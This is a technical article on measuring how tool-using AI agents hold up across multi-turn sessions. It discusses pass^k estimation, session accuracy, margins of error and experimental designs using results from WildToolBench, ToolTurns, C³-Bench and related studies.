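| Books the right table but tells the user it's at nine | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless a milestone covers the reply | Should fail |
| Books the right table twice | Fail | Fail | Pass, unless a minefield covers it | Should fail |

For most missions that change something, the best approach is to check the final state and have a judge compare the agent's reply with the tool results from the whole session. A decision tree is a good addition if the tester also cares about speed.

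### Clarifying questions and plain replies

An agent passes a chat mission if it doesn't call a tool, so an agent that never calls one passes every chat mission. Hammer2.1-1.5B had the highest chat score in WildToolBench, at 96.09%, but completed only 4.69% of single-tool missions. Its overall accuracy was 25.88%, close to the 25% an agent would get by never calling a tool, since a quarter of the missions are chat. The tester should report chat accuracy next to accuracy on tool missions and treat 25% as the baseline on a balanced set.

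Counting tool calls also doesn't show whether the reply is true. When the Lisbon user asks, "It wasn't going to rain, was it?", an agent could reply without calling a tool and still get the forecast wrong. The tester needs to write down which fact the reply must contain and have a person or a language model check for it.

Clarifying missions also start with a reply rather than a tool call, but Hammer2.1-1.5B completed only 1.17% of them. Avoiding tools is evidently not enough to pass, probably because the agent must also make the right tool calls after the user answers.

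The agent's clarifying question also needs checking. If the user's reply is fixed as "The 13th, please", the agent gets the date even if it asked for the city, and a score based only on tool calls would miss the mistake. To catch this, the tester can label each clarifying mission with the missing detail and check that the agent asks for it before making a call that depends on it.

ToolTurns gives credit for questions only through the details they get from the simulated user, so an agent can ask several unnecessary ones and still pass. GPT-4o-mini sent the user about three messages per session through the tool meant for questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 sent fewer than one. Some of GPT-4o-mini's messages contained answers, which left the mission open when it should have ended. Counting the questions that ask for something the user has already said would measure how much unnecessary questioning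 a real user would have to put up with.

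## Turning mission scores into a measure of robustness

Scoring every mission produces a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each session and a column for each mission's position in the session. GPT-4o's grid in WildToolBench has 256 rows, four columns and 562 passes. Any single score calculated from the grid leaves out some of the information in it, and two reasonable scores can rank the same agents differently.

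### Six summaries

In the table, A₁ is accuracy on the first mission of a session and A_N is accuracy on the last.

| Summary | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mission accuracy | Passes divided by all missions | How often does a request succeed? |
| Position curve | Passes in each column divided by the number of sessions | Where in the session does accuracy fall? |
| Absolute drop | A₁ − A_N | How many points has the agent lost by the end? |
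| Retention | A_N / A₁ | What share of its opening accuracy does it keep? |
| Session accuracy | Rows without a failure divided by all rows | How often does a user get everything they asked for? |
| Consistency | Run the same sessions several times and count those that succeed every time | Would the same session succeed again? |

The first five need only one run of the test. For four of the models that Yu and colleagues tested on WildToolBench, they come out as follows:

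| Agent | Position curve | Mean | Drop (points) | Retention | Session accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73%, 55%, 46%, 46% | 54.9% | 27.0 | 63% | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61%, 50%, 48%, 43% | 50.4% | 17.6 | 71% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 62%, 50%, 45%, 39% | 49.1% | 23.0 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 26%, 26%, 27%, 25% | 25.9% | 1.6 | 94% | 0.0% |

GPT-5's accuracy falls four points less than GPT-4o's, but only because it starts lower; both models keep 63% of their opening accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 have almost the same mean score, but Claude completed 29 whole sessions and GPT-5 completed 15.

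Retention is similar to an existing measure of robustness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. They divide accuracy under each change by accuracy in normal conditions and cap the result at 1. Retention is calculated the same way, with the last mission as the changed condition.

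The drop and retention both leave out scores from the middle of the session. In ToolTurns, Claude Opus 4.8's drop was 6.1 points, but its score fell by 9.3 points at the first follow-up. Testers should always publish the whole curve of scores.

### Why a weak agent can show a small drop

An agent can lose accuracy during a session only on missions it could have completed at the start. Suppose two agents each lose track of the conversation in a tenth of later missions. Otherwise, one would complete 90% of missions and the other 50%. The stronger agent's accuracy falls to 81% and the weaker one's to 45%. The weaker agent's drop is four points smaller, even though both are equally bad at following a conversation.

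Retention corrects for this, since both agents keep 90% of their opening accuracy, but only if the weaker agent's other failures are unrelated to how much a mission depends on the conversation. If it already fails the kinds of mission where accuracy drops most in a long session, the missions it still completes will be easy at every position, so its retention will be high.

GPT-5.4-mini, which had the smallest drop in ToolTurns, may be an example. It kept 96% of its opening accuracy (57.6% to 55.5%), compared with 92% for Opus 4.8, so dividing by the opening score doesn't change which of the two looks steadier. GPT-5.4-mini tends to answer without tools, which can lower accuracy on the opening request as much as on the follow-ups. Hammer2.1-1.5B is the extreme case. It hardly ever calls a tool, and it has the flattest curve in the table but didn't complete a single session.

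A fairer comparison uses only the sessions in which both agents completed the first mission. Both then start from 100%, and the tester can compare their accuracy on the later missions. These sessions will be easier than average, so the results are not a good estimate of how often either agent will satisfy a user.

### The independence baseline

If success on one mission had no bearing on success on another, session accuracy would equal the product of the position curve. For GPT-4o on WildToolBench this is

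0.7266 × 0.5508 × 0.4609 × 0.4570 ≈ 0.084

or about 22 of the 256 sessions. GPT-4o completed 30 (11.72%). The same calculation gives a figure below the observed one for 15 of the 16 proprietary models in the full results, and the exception, Doubao-1.5, misses by less than one session. ToolTurns has the same pattern. Gholami and colleagues point out that Opus 4.8's mean accuracy of 69.6% would give about 34% for three independent missions (0.696³), while the observed session accuracy is 39.8%.

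Successes therefore cluster in some sessions more than they would by chance. The amount of clustering explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more sessions than GPT-5. The product is 6.3% for Claude, which completed 11.3% of sessions, and 5.5% for GPT-5, which completed 5.9%. The two models had a similar number of passes, but Claude's were concentrated in the same sessions, while GPT-5's were spread almost as evenly as expected by chance.

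Gholami and colleagues suggest that clustering may occur because some sessions are harder than others, or because an agent that finds the right tool and context early may go on succeeding. Differences in difficulty are enough to produce the ToolTurns figure. Suppose that no mission affects any other, and that the agent completes 87% of missions in half of the sessions and 53% in the other half. Its mean accuracy is 70%, and it completes 66% of the easy sessions (0.87³) and 15% of the hard ones (0.53³), or about 40% overall.

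Mistakes that carry forward also cause clustering, because they add failures to sessions the agent has already failed. The invented agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 50% after its own mistakes had a session accuracy of 41%, but the product of the accuracies on its position curve is only 27%. So a session accuracy above the product could come from uneven difficulty, mistakes that carry forward, or both. In WildToolBench, where the history appears to be correct for every agent, uneven difficulty is the more likely cause.

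A low session accuracy is even weaker evidence that errors spread from one mission to the next. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each mission, regardless of how the others went, would complete only about 13% of four-mission sessions (0.6⁴), which is close to the best session accuracy in WildToolBench.

Session accuracy also depends on the number of missions, so scores from benchmarks with different session lengths aren't directly comparable. Taking the Nth root of the score, where N is the number of missions per session, removes much of this effect. The best WildToolBench score, 14.45% over four missions, is what an agent would get if it had a 62% chance of completing each mission, independent of the others. The best ToolTurns score, 39.8% over three missions, corresponds to 74%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12.

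### Running the same session again

All of these figures can come from a single run, but an agent may succeed once and fail the next time a user makes the same request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this consistency called *pass^k*, the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works, but a customer service agent usually gets only one attempt with each customer.

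To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent gets every mission of the Lisbon session right in six runs out of eight, and the tester wants pass^3. There are 56 ways to choose three runs from eight, and 20 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 20/56, or 36%. Counting whole sessions makes sense for an agent that continues from its own history, because the third mission isn't quite the same test when the first two went differently.

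Some researchers use a simpler formula, (c/n)^k, which gives 42% in the same example. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines pass^k this way. But Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this formula overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of success on each run, the true pass^2 is 25%. Over two runs, the agent has a 25% chance of succeeding twice, a 50% chance of succeeding once and a 25% chance of failing both times. The simpler formula scores these outcomes as 100%, 25% and 0%, which gives a weighted average of 37.5%. The correct formula scores them as 100%, 0% and 0%, which gives a weighted average of 25%.

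The error can be large when k is large. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task that fails once should count as zero, but the simple formula gives it 36% (0.95²⁰).

This may have affected one of the largest recent tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. It reports a pass^20 of 17.60% for the model Kimi-K3, or 89.2 of the 507 tasks. The correct formula gives a whole number of tasks when k equals the number of runs, so the team probably used the simple formula. The true figure is therefore probably lower. Milletarì and Kundu, who published their warning three months later, were both on that team.

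The table compares these results with two sets of results from τ²-Bench. *GRADUS* (2026) reports the average over three kinds of customer service, and *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports retail results for a model trained for tool use. The last column shows pass^k divided by single-run accuracy, which *SEATauBench* (2026) uses as a robustness score.

| Agent | Test | One run | All k runs | k | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
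| Claude Opus 5 | Business tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | Business tasks | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business tasks | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 90% | 82% | 3 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | τ²-Bench | 86% | 76% | 3 | 88% |
| LOGIGEN-32B | τ²-Bench retail | 81.6% | 56.1% | 4 | 69% |

Kimi-K3 is nine points behind Opus 5 on a single run and 30 points behind over 20 runs. Opus 5 evidently succeeds almost every time on about half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be only 0.03%. The tester therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, rather than raise the mean accuracy to the power k.

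Scores fall further when conversations are harder. On *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, even the strongest agents solve only about a third of the tasks in all three trials.

Results are comparable only if k and the source of variation are the same. Li and colleagues used a setting that let the model vary its answers, and their simulated user also phrased things differently from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so most of the variation in their tests came from small differences in how the computers did the calculations.

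Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and combined several measures of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across 15 models released over about two years, they found much smaller gains in reliability than in accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1. They designed the score to keep reliability separate from ability, but someone choosing an agent has little use for consistent failure, which pass^k does not reward.

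A developer can get more detail by sorting tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. The agent can complete the tasks in the middle group, but not reliably.

### How much could be chance?

Gemini 2.0 Thinking has the best session accuracy in WildToolBench, 14.45%, and GPT-4o is sixth with 11.72%. The difference is 37 sessions against 30. The 95% margin of error for a share p of S sessions is approximately

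1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / S)

which gives 4.3 points for Gemini and 3.9 for GPT-4o. Each margin is wider than the gap of 2.7 points between them. The leader of a table of 57 models is also likely to have been luckier than average.

Scores in smaller categories are much less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on serial missions with 10 correct answers, apparently out of 16. Its true success rate could plausibly be from 39% to 82%, a range that includes the next-best score of 43.75%.

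Because both agents attempted the same sessions, the tester can use a paired comparison, which counts only the sessions that one agent completed and the other failed. If Gemini and GPT-4o both completed 20 of the same sessions, then Gemini completed 17 that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o completed 10 that Gemini failed. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Gemini's lead of seven sessions would pass the usual 5% test only if GPT-4o had completed no more than one session that Gemini failed. Yu and colleagues say they provide the records of all 57 models, so anyone with access to them could count the actual split.

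**Missions in the same session aren't independent.** They share a user, a subject and a set of tools, so an agent that finds one easy will probably do well on the others. Opus 4.8's results in ToolTurns cover 7,860 missions. If these are as clustered as in the example of easy and hard sessions, they give about as much information as 6,200 independent missions. The effect is small here because each session has only three missions and the clustering is mild.

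Repeated runs of the same mission are much more alike, so treating them as independent is a worse mistake. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The *standard error*, about half the 95% margin, was 7.3 points when calculated correctly and 2.5 when they treated the 400 runs as separate tasks. The same happens with real agents. Treating Opus 5's 10,140 runs on the business tasks as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, but Li and colleagues, who allow for the repeats, report 1.9.

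Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the uncertainty in mean accuracy shows what extra runs can achieve:

variance = (V + W/n) / M

M is the number of tasks, n is the number of runs per task, V is how much the agent's true success rate varies between tasks, and W is the average variation between runs of one task. More runs per task reduce only the W part. To predict performance on new sessions, a tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore use them on as many different sessions as possible. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency, and they may take less work, since someone has to write and check each new session.

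A published margin of error may also leave out some of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after further training. Mean accuracy rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, a gain they report as 9.3 points with a standard error of 1.1. Variation between the 20 runs of each task would alone produce almost exactly that error, so the reported error appears to leave out the uncertainty from testing only these 104 tasks. The result is strong evidence that training helped on these tasks, but the margin for new tasks would be wider.

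A method called the *paired bootstrap* can include both kinds of uncertainty. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a version for repeated tasks, which is easy to adapt to sessions:

1. Draw sessions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep every mission and every run of each drawn session, for both agents.
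3. Recalculate the difference between the agents.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing whole sessions keeps related missions together. The same procedure also gives a margin of error for the drop, retention and session accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini's drop of 2.1 points in ToolTurns has a margin of roughly 2.5 points, even with 2,620 sessions, so its accuracy may not have fallen at all. The drop of 6.1 points for Opus 4.8 is too large to be chance.

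When two agents' scores are very close, repeating the whole test is a sensible check. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) found Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks out of 555 in its first round, and ran two more to test whether the order held.

### A minimum reporting set

A reader needs at least the information in this table to judge a claim about robustness. The right-hand column gives that information for GPT-4o on WildToolBench, as far as the published results allow.

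| What to report | GPT-4o on WildToolBench |
|---|---|
| Number and length of sessions | 256 sessions of four missions |
| Whose history the agent continued from | Apparently a correct record, including tool calls |
| Passes at each position | 186, 141, 118 and 117 |
| Mean mission accuracy, with a margin that allows for clustering | 54.9%, give or take at least 3 points |
| Session accuracy, with its margin and the independence baseline | 11.7%, give or take 3.9 points; baseline 8.4% |
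| Runs per session, model settings and pass^k | Default settings; no repeated runs reported |
| Paired difference from each rival, with its margin | Not reported |

The table omits the drop and retention because readers can calculate them from the passes at each position. Testers should also publish the grid, with a pass or failure for every mission in every run, so that others can make paired comparisons with future agents.

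## Finding out why later missions fail

A falling position curve shows that an agent does worse later in a session, but it doesn't show why. There are at least five possible causes:

- **Hidden information:** the user leaves out something that the agent has to find in the history.
- **Distance:** the missing information is several missions back.
- **A change of action type:** the agent has to stop calling tools and reply, for example, or the reverse.
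- **Harder tool combinations:** the mission needs calls that depend on each other.
- **A longer context:** the agent has more text to read, whether or not it needs any of it.

Most of the evidence comes from the three benchmarks led by Peijie Yu, which probably share one set of missions.

### Hidden and distant information

In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues scored 15 models on each kind of dependence. Four of the general models did as follows:

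| Agent | Reference ("implicit") | Omitted information ("ellipsis") | Distant mission ("long-term") |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 57.31% | 54.17% | 43.58% |
| GPT-4o | 42.69% | 52.92% | 34.64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.99% | 42.08% | 31.84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.11% | 47.08% | 28.49% |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worst when the information was distant. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, scored below 14% on all three kinds. Yu and colleagues rank omitted information as the next hardest, but only eight of the 15 models scored lower on it than on reference.

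The three groups also contain different mixtures of action types. Hammer2.1-1.5B passes little except chat missions, so its score on a group roughly indicates the group's share of chat missions. With the short record in C³-Bench, it scored 31% on reference, 21% on omitted information and 17% on distant information. Chat missions are easy for most agents, and the distant group seems to have the fewest. For o1, which completed 91% of chat missions and about half of the others, having fewer chat missions could account for nearly half of the 14-point gap between reference and distant information, but would explain only about two points of the 11-point gap between omitted and distant information. Distance therefore probably makes missions harder.

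Distant information also occurs mainly in the third and fourth missions. To isolate the effect of distance, a tester should compare missions of the same action type at the same position in the sequence.

### Points or percentages?

In C³-Bench, Yu and colleagues report that accuracy falls by 28.7% because of dependencies between tools, by 11.0% because of distant information, and by 10.1% with each further mission. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. The table recalculates them from the detailed scores, which cover 18 models for tool dependencies and 19 for the other two:

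| Comparison | Published fall | Average scores | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel missions against serial and mixed ones | 28.7% | 46.6% → 19.0% | 27.6 | 59% |
| Nearby information against distant | 11.0% | 39.5% → 30.0% | 9.5 | 24% |
| Each further mission | 10.1% | 59.8% → 32.3% over three steps | 9.1 per step | 19% per step |

The published figures are clearly percentage points. They differ slightly from the recalculated ones, probably because Yu and colleagues averaged over a different set of models.

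Accuracy declined unevenly across the four mission positions. It averaged 59.8%, 43.1%, 36.5% and 32.3%, falling by about 17 points at the second mission, seven at the third and four at the fourth. The average drop per further mission is therefore not a reliable way to predict what happens in a session of ten missions.

The 28.7-point figure does little to explain why later missions fail. In a balanced set, multi-tool missions are as common at the start of a session as at the end, so their difficulty lowers the success rate throughout the session but doesn't make it decline from start to end. The figure may also reflect mission length as well as dependence between tool calls. Mixed missions seem to average about 6.5 tool calls, and an agent has more chances to make a mistake in a longer mission, even if none of the calls depend on each other.

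### Changes of action type

To study the effect of changing action type, Yu and colleagues used the *debiased descent direction* (DDD), which compares the missions that an agent loses and gains when the record also shows the earlier tool calls:

DDD = (lost / gained) ÷ (right both times / all missions)

They calculated it separately for each policy transition frequency, which is the number of times the action type changes in a session. They describe all but six models as sensitive to these changes, and their headline figure of 68% is consistent with 13 of 19 models. Reasoning models were less sensitive than other models in the same series, and larger Qwen2.5 models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

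Dividing by accuracy is meant to make strong and weak agents comparable. Suppose the agent is right on a share p of missions with the short record. With the full record, it loses a share a of its right answers and corrects a share b of its wrong ones. The ratio is then

lost / gained = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

Dividing by p / (1 − p) would remove the effect of accuracy. Yu and colleagues instead divide by the share of missions that were right both times, which is p(1 − a). The result still depends on accuracy, and it counts the losses twice, because each lost mission also makes the divisor smaller.

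The correction can also create an effect where none exists. In this invented example, ten missions in each group change from right to wrong by chance and ten change the other way:

| Group of 100 missions | Right both times | Lost | Gained | Wrong both times | DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes of type | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Three changes of type | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 3.3 |

Seeing the tool calls had no overall effect in either group. The DDD still rises by two thirds because the missions in the second group are harder. It would rise less for a more accurate agent, which may partly explain why reasoning models and larger models look less sensitive. A tester can avoid these problems by reporting, for each group, the share of right answers lost and the share of wrong answers corrected, along with how much both vary when the same test is repeated.

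The number of changes is also tied to position, since only a four-mission session can have three of them. The next table shows how the 768 entries with two to four missions divide up if every order is equally common. The last column uses the average position scores above to show what accuracy would be if changes of type had no effect:

| Changes of type | Two missions | Three missions | Four missions | Expected accuracy |
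|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 41% |
| 1 | 192 | 96 | 36 | 40% |
| 2 | – | 144 | 108 | 35% |
| 3 | – | – | 108 | 32% |

A mission's position in the sequence would alone produce a fall of nine points, or about a fifth. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues attribute falls of up to 30% in changeable sessions to harder requests and self-conditioning. If they grouped the missions in the same way, position could account for much of these falls.

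A fairer comparison groups entries only by whether the final mission has the same action type as the one before it. In a balanced set of 768 entries, the type is the same in 192 and different in 576. Both groups contain the same mixture of positions and final action types, so neither position nor final action type can explain a difference between the groups.

### Longer conversations

Length alone probably doesn't explain the decline in Yu's benchmarks. WildToolBench sessions average only about five turns, and all 19 models in the detailed C³-Bench results did better with the full record, which is longer.

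Scores also fall steeply early in conversations without tools. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups, reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. One earlier exchange adds little text, so the follow-up questions are probably harder to answer.

Length may matter more in very long conversations, where its effect depends on the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares how agents use earlier evidence in shallow conversations, in deep ones, and after compaction, which shortens the stored conversation. In 76 of 100 cases, GPT-5 used the evidence correctly in all three conditions. Open models varied much more. Qwen3-VL-4B recovered substantially after compaction, which suggests that the amount of text was part of its problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, got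 slightly worse after compaction.

### Separating position from dependence

The first mission in Yu's benchmarks has no history to depend on. Every later mission depends on the history because Yu and colleagues deliberately hide part of what the agent needs. A mission's position and its dependence on history therefore change together at the second mission, where the largest fall occurs. An agent could produce this curve even if it would do equally well on a complete request at any point in the session.

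ToolTurns has a related problem. Its opening requests are vague, but the agent can get the missing details by asking, whereas the follow-ups build on what the agent has already told the user. The drop that Gholami and colleagues found therefore doesn't measure the effect of dependence alone.

To separate the two, the tester can write a complete and a dependent version of the same mission and try each one early and late in a session. For the Lisbon flight mission, the complete version would be "Find flights from Dublin to Lisbon on 12 June, returning on 14 June," and the dependent version would be "How about flights there from Dublin, out on the first day and back on the last?" A dependent mission can't come first, so the early position has to be second. The late position could be sixth, with four unrelated missions at the start of the session.

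In all four versions, the weather mission that supplies the city and dates should come immediately before the flight mission. This keeps the distance to the information and the previous action type the same. Every agent should also get a reference history, so that its own mistakes don't affect the result. These numbers are invented:

| | Second mission | Sixth mission |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 80% | 76% |
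| Dependent request | 66% | 54% |

An ordinary position curve makes a comparison like the one between the 80% and the 54%, which shows a fall of 26 points. The table divides that fall into three parts. Moving the complete request to the sixth position accounts for four points, and making the early request dependent accounts for 14. The remaining eight points appear only when the request is both late and dependent, so this agent gets worse at recovering information as the session gets longer. Position alone does little harm, so a developer should work mainly on how the agent interprets dependent requests.

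The tester would need nearly 500 missions per cell to distinguish that eight-point remainder from chance if each of the four cells used different missions. Using the same missions in every cell usually reduces the number needed.

The same approach works for the other causes:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Move the unrelated missions between the weather and flight missions | The request and its position |
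| Change of action type | Replace the mission just before the request with one of a different type | The request, its position and the distance to its information |
| Tool combination | Use tools that need each other's output in place of independent ones | The number of calls and the position |
| Longer context | Lengthen the earlier replies with irrelevant text | The missions and their order |

### The nearest controlled experiment

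Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the task the same and changed only how the user delivered the information. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and divided each into pieces. For example, a request for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5 became an opening message asking for a 35-minute playlist, followed by messages that added the artists and times. They then tested 15 models in three conditions:

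- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Combined:** all the pieces as a list in one message.
- **Spread:** no more than one new piece in each message, from a simulated user.

The combined condition shows whether rewording the instruction did any harm. With ten runs per instruction, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

One of the six kinds of task was writing tool calls, using material from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

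| Model | Full | Combined | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 97.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 50.8% |

Rewording made almost no difference to the average, but spreading the information over several messages lowered it by 39 points. Across all six kinds of task, the average relative fall was also 39%. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that each conversation is scored on its best answer, so the models did worse in the spread condition despite having several attempts.

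In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to cause the problem, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. This resembles the early fall in C³-Bench.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information, using four of the six kinds of task. GPT-4o scored 90.9% in the combined condition and 59.1% in the spread condition. When the user restated everything in a final message, the score rose to 76.6%. The model then had all the information in one place, as in the combined condition, but still scored 14 points lower, so the earlier conversation must have hurt its performance. They found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers.

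Most of the loss was in consistency. On average, a model's near-best score on an instruction was 16% lower in the spread condition than in the full condition, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Running each session only once would not reveal this loss of consistency.

The experiment is strong evidence that splitting information across messages lowers accuracy, but it splits a single mission, like a long clarifying mission, rather than testing a series of missions. The final restatement gives the complete request late in the conversation, but it follows the model's own attempts at the same task, so its score doesn't show how much a late position alone would lower accuracy. Laban and colleagues argue that tests in which each message sets a separate subtask overestimate how well models handle conversation.

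Later work has found the same effect, with some exceptions. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their performance in the combined condition, and that training aimed at the problem reduced the loss. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

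*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies a similar design to systems that search for documents before answering. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded as conversational clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them across several messages. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so the loss is not inevitable. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* also reports substantial drops in performance across model families when users revise or redirect a request during the conversation.

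### Using the error logs

A tester who can't run a controlled experiment can still learn something from how the agent failed. C³-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, divides errors into tool errors and parameter errors. Tool errors made up 83% of o1's total and 76% of GPT-4o's. This suggests that the agents didn't mainly fail by carrying forward the wrong city or date, since those mistakes would count as parameter errors.

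However, when a message leaves out information given earlier, models can fail in several ways. In one C³-Bench session, a pilot asks about the weather at San Francisco International Airport and then writes, "Weather alerts, delay information?" GPT-4.1 makes both calls correctly. Gemini 2.0 Thinking asks which airport the pilot means, o1 asks for a region code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the delays but does not check the alerts. None of these failures involves a wrong parameter value, but at least one comes from not using the history.

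WildToolBench has more detailed categories. These are shares of each model's errors:

| Error | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 24.6% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrongful refusal | 3.3% | 12.1% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong tool or missing information | 8.0% | 21.7% | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Needless call | 23.1% | 14.5% | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Wrong parameter value | 12.3% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

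Yu and colleagues call Gemini cautious and Grok eager because Gemini has more errors in the first row and fewer in the third. But combining the two kinds of refusal narrows the gap in refusals to 28% against 21%. Yu and colleagues don't clearly explain how the two kinds differ, so a tester should define the categories before labelling errors.

Each type of error suggests a cause to investigate:

| Error | Likely cause | How to check |
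|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A hard tool combination, or a misunderstood reference | Give the agent the complete version of the request |
| Needless call | A habit carried over from earlier tool missions | Compare the same request after a chat mission and after a tool mission |
| Wrongful refusal or unnecessary question | Failure to find information in the history | Look for the missing detail in the record the agent received |
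| Wrong parameter value | Confusion between missions, or an invented value | Search the history for the wrong value |

For example, if the agent searches for flights on 21 June and that date appears in an earlier mission, it probably took the date from the wrong request. If the date appears nowhere, the agent may have invented it.

The tester should count each type of error per 100 missions at each position in the sequence, because a type's share of all errors can mislead. Suppose an agent makes five needless calls per 100 missions at every position, while its total errors per 100 missions rise from 20 to 50. Needless calls fall from 25% of its errors to 10%, although the agent is no better at avoiding them. The tester should first investigate the types of error that become more frequent per 100 missions.

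## Comparing general and specialised agents

The claim that specialised agents lose accuracy faster than general ones over a session comes from benchmarks led by Peijie Yu. Multi-Mission Tool Bench compared seven of the better models among its 24, four general and three specialised, on sessions of one to four missions. The specialised models did about as well as the stronger general ones on single missions, but their accuracy fell rapidly in longer sessions. In C³-Bench, which covers 49 models, xLAM-2-32B beat most general models on single missions, but specialised models as a group had the "sharpest accuracy drop" over several missions.

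The WildToolBench paper covers 57 models. Two specialised ones, xLAM-2-70B and watt-tool-8b, often called the wrong tool, and Yu and colleagues suggest that "specialization can lead to brittleness". The three benchmarks probably share one set of missions, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

In the first paper, Yu and colleagues write that specialised models "experience a faster decline in accuracy", referring to the decline as models get smaller, not as the number of missions grows. Accuracy fell faster in the specialised Hammer2.1 series than in the general Qwen2.5 series. WildToolBench has the same pattern. Between the 7B and 0.5B versions (7 billion and half a billion parameters), accuracy falls from 46.9% to 25.5% for Hammer2.1 and from 45.0% to 31.4% for Qwen2.5. This is a reason to be wary of very small specialised models.

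### Recalculating the decline

The main results table for WildToolBench gives the accuracy of 16 models at each position in the session. Yu and colleagues don't average these scores by kind of agent, but the calculation is simple:

| Kind of agent | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 | Drop (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary general (7 models) | 69.6% | 56.6% | 49.8% | 44.9% | 24.7 | 65% |
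| Open general (5) | 70.3% | 55.6% | 47.2% | 41.1% | 29.2 | 58% |
| Specialised (4) | 66.7% | 51.3% | 42.3% | 37.6% | 29.1 | 56% |

The specialised models lost 4.4 points more than the proprietary general ones, but declined at nearly the same rate as the open general ones. The specialised models were still less accurate at every position, including the first.

Individual models vary much more than the group averages. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, had the largest drop in the table at 35.2 points, followed by watt-tool-8b at 33.2 and ToolACE2-8B at 32.4. GPT-4o lost 27.0 points, and the specialised Hammer2.1-7B lost only 23.4.

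Size also differs between the groups. Three of the four specialised models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the open general group includes some very large models. The full results contain a fairer set of rivals:

| Agent | Kind | Mission 1 | Mission 4 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-8b | Specialised | 68.8% | 35.5% | 33.2 |
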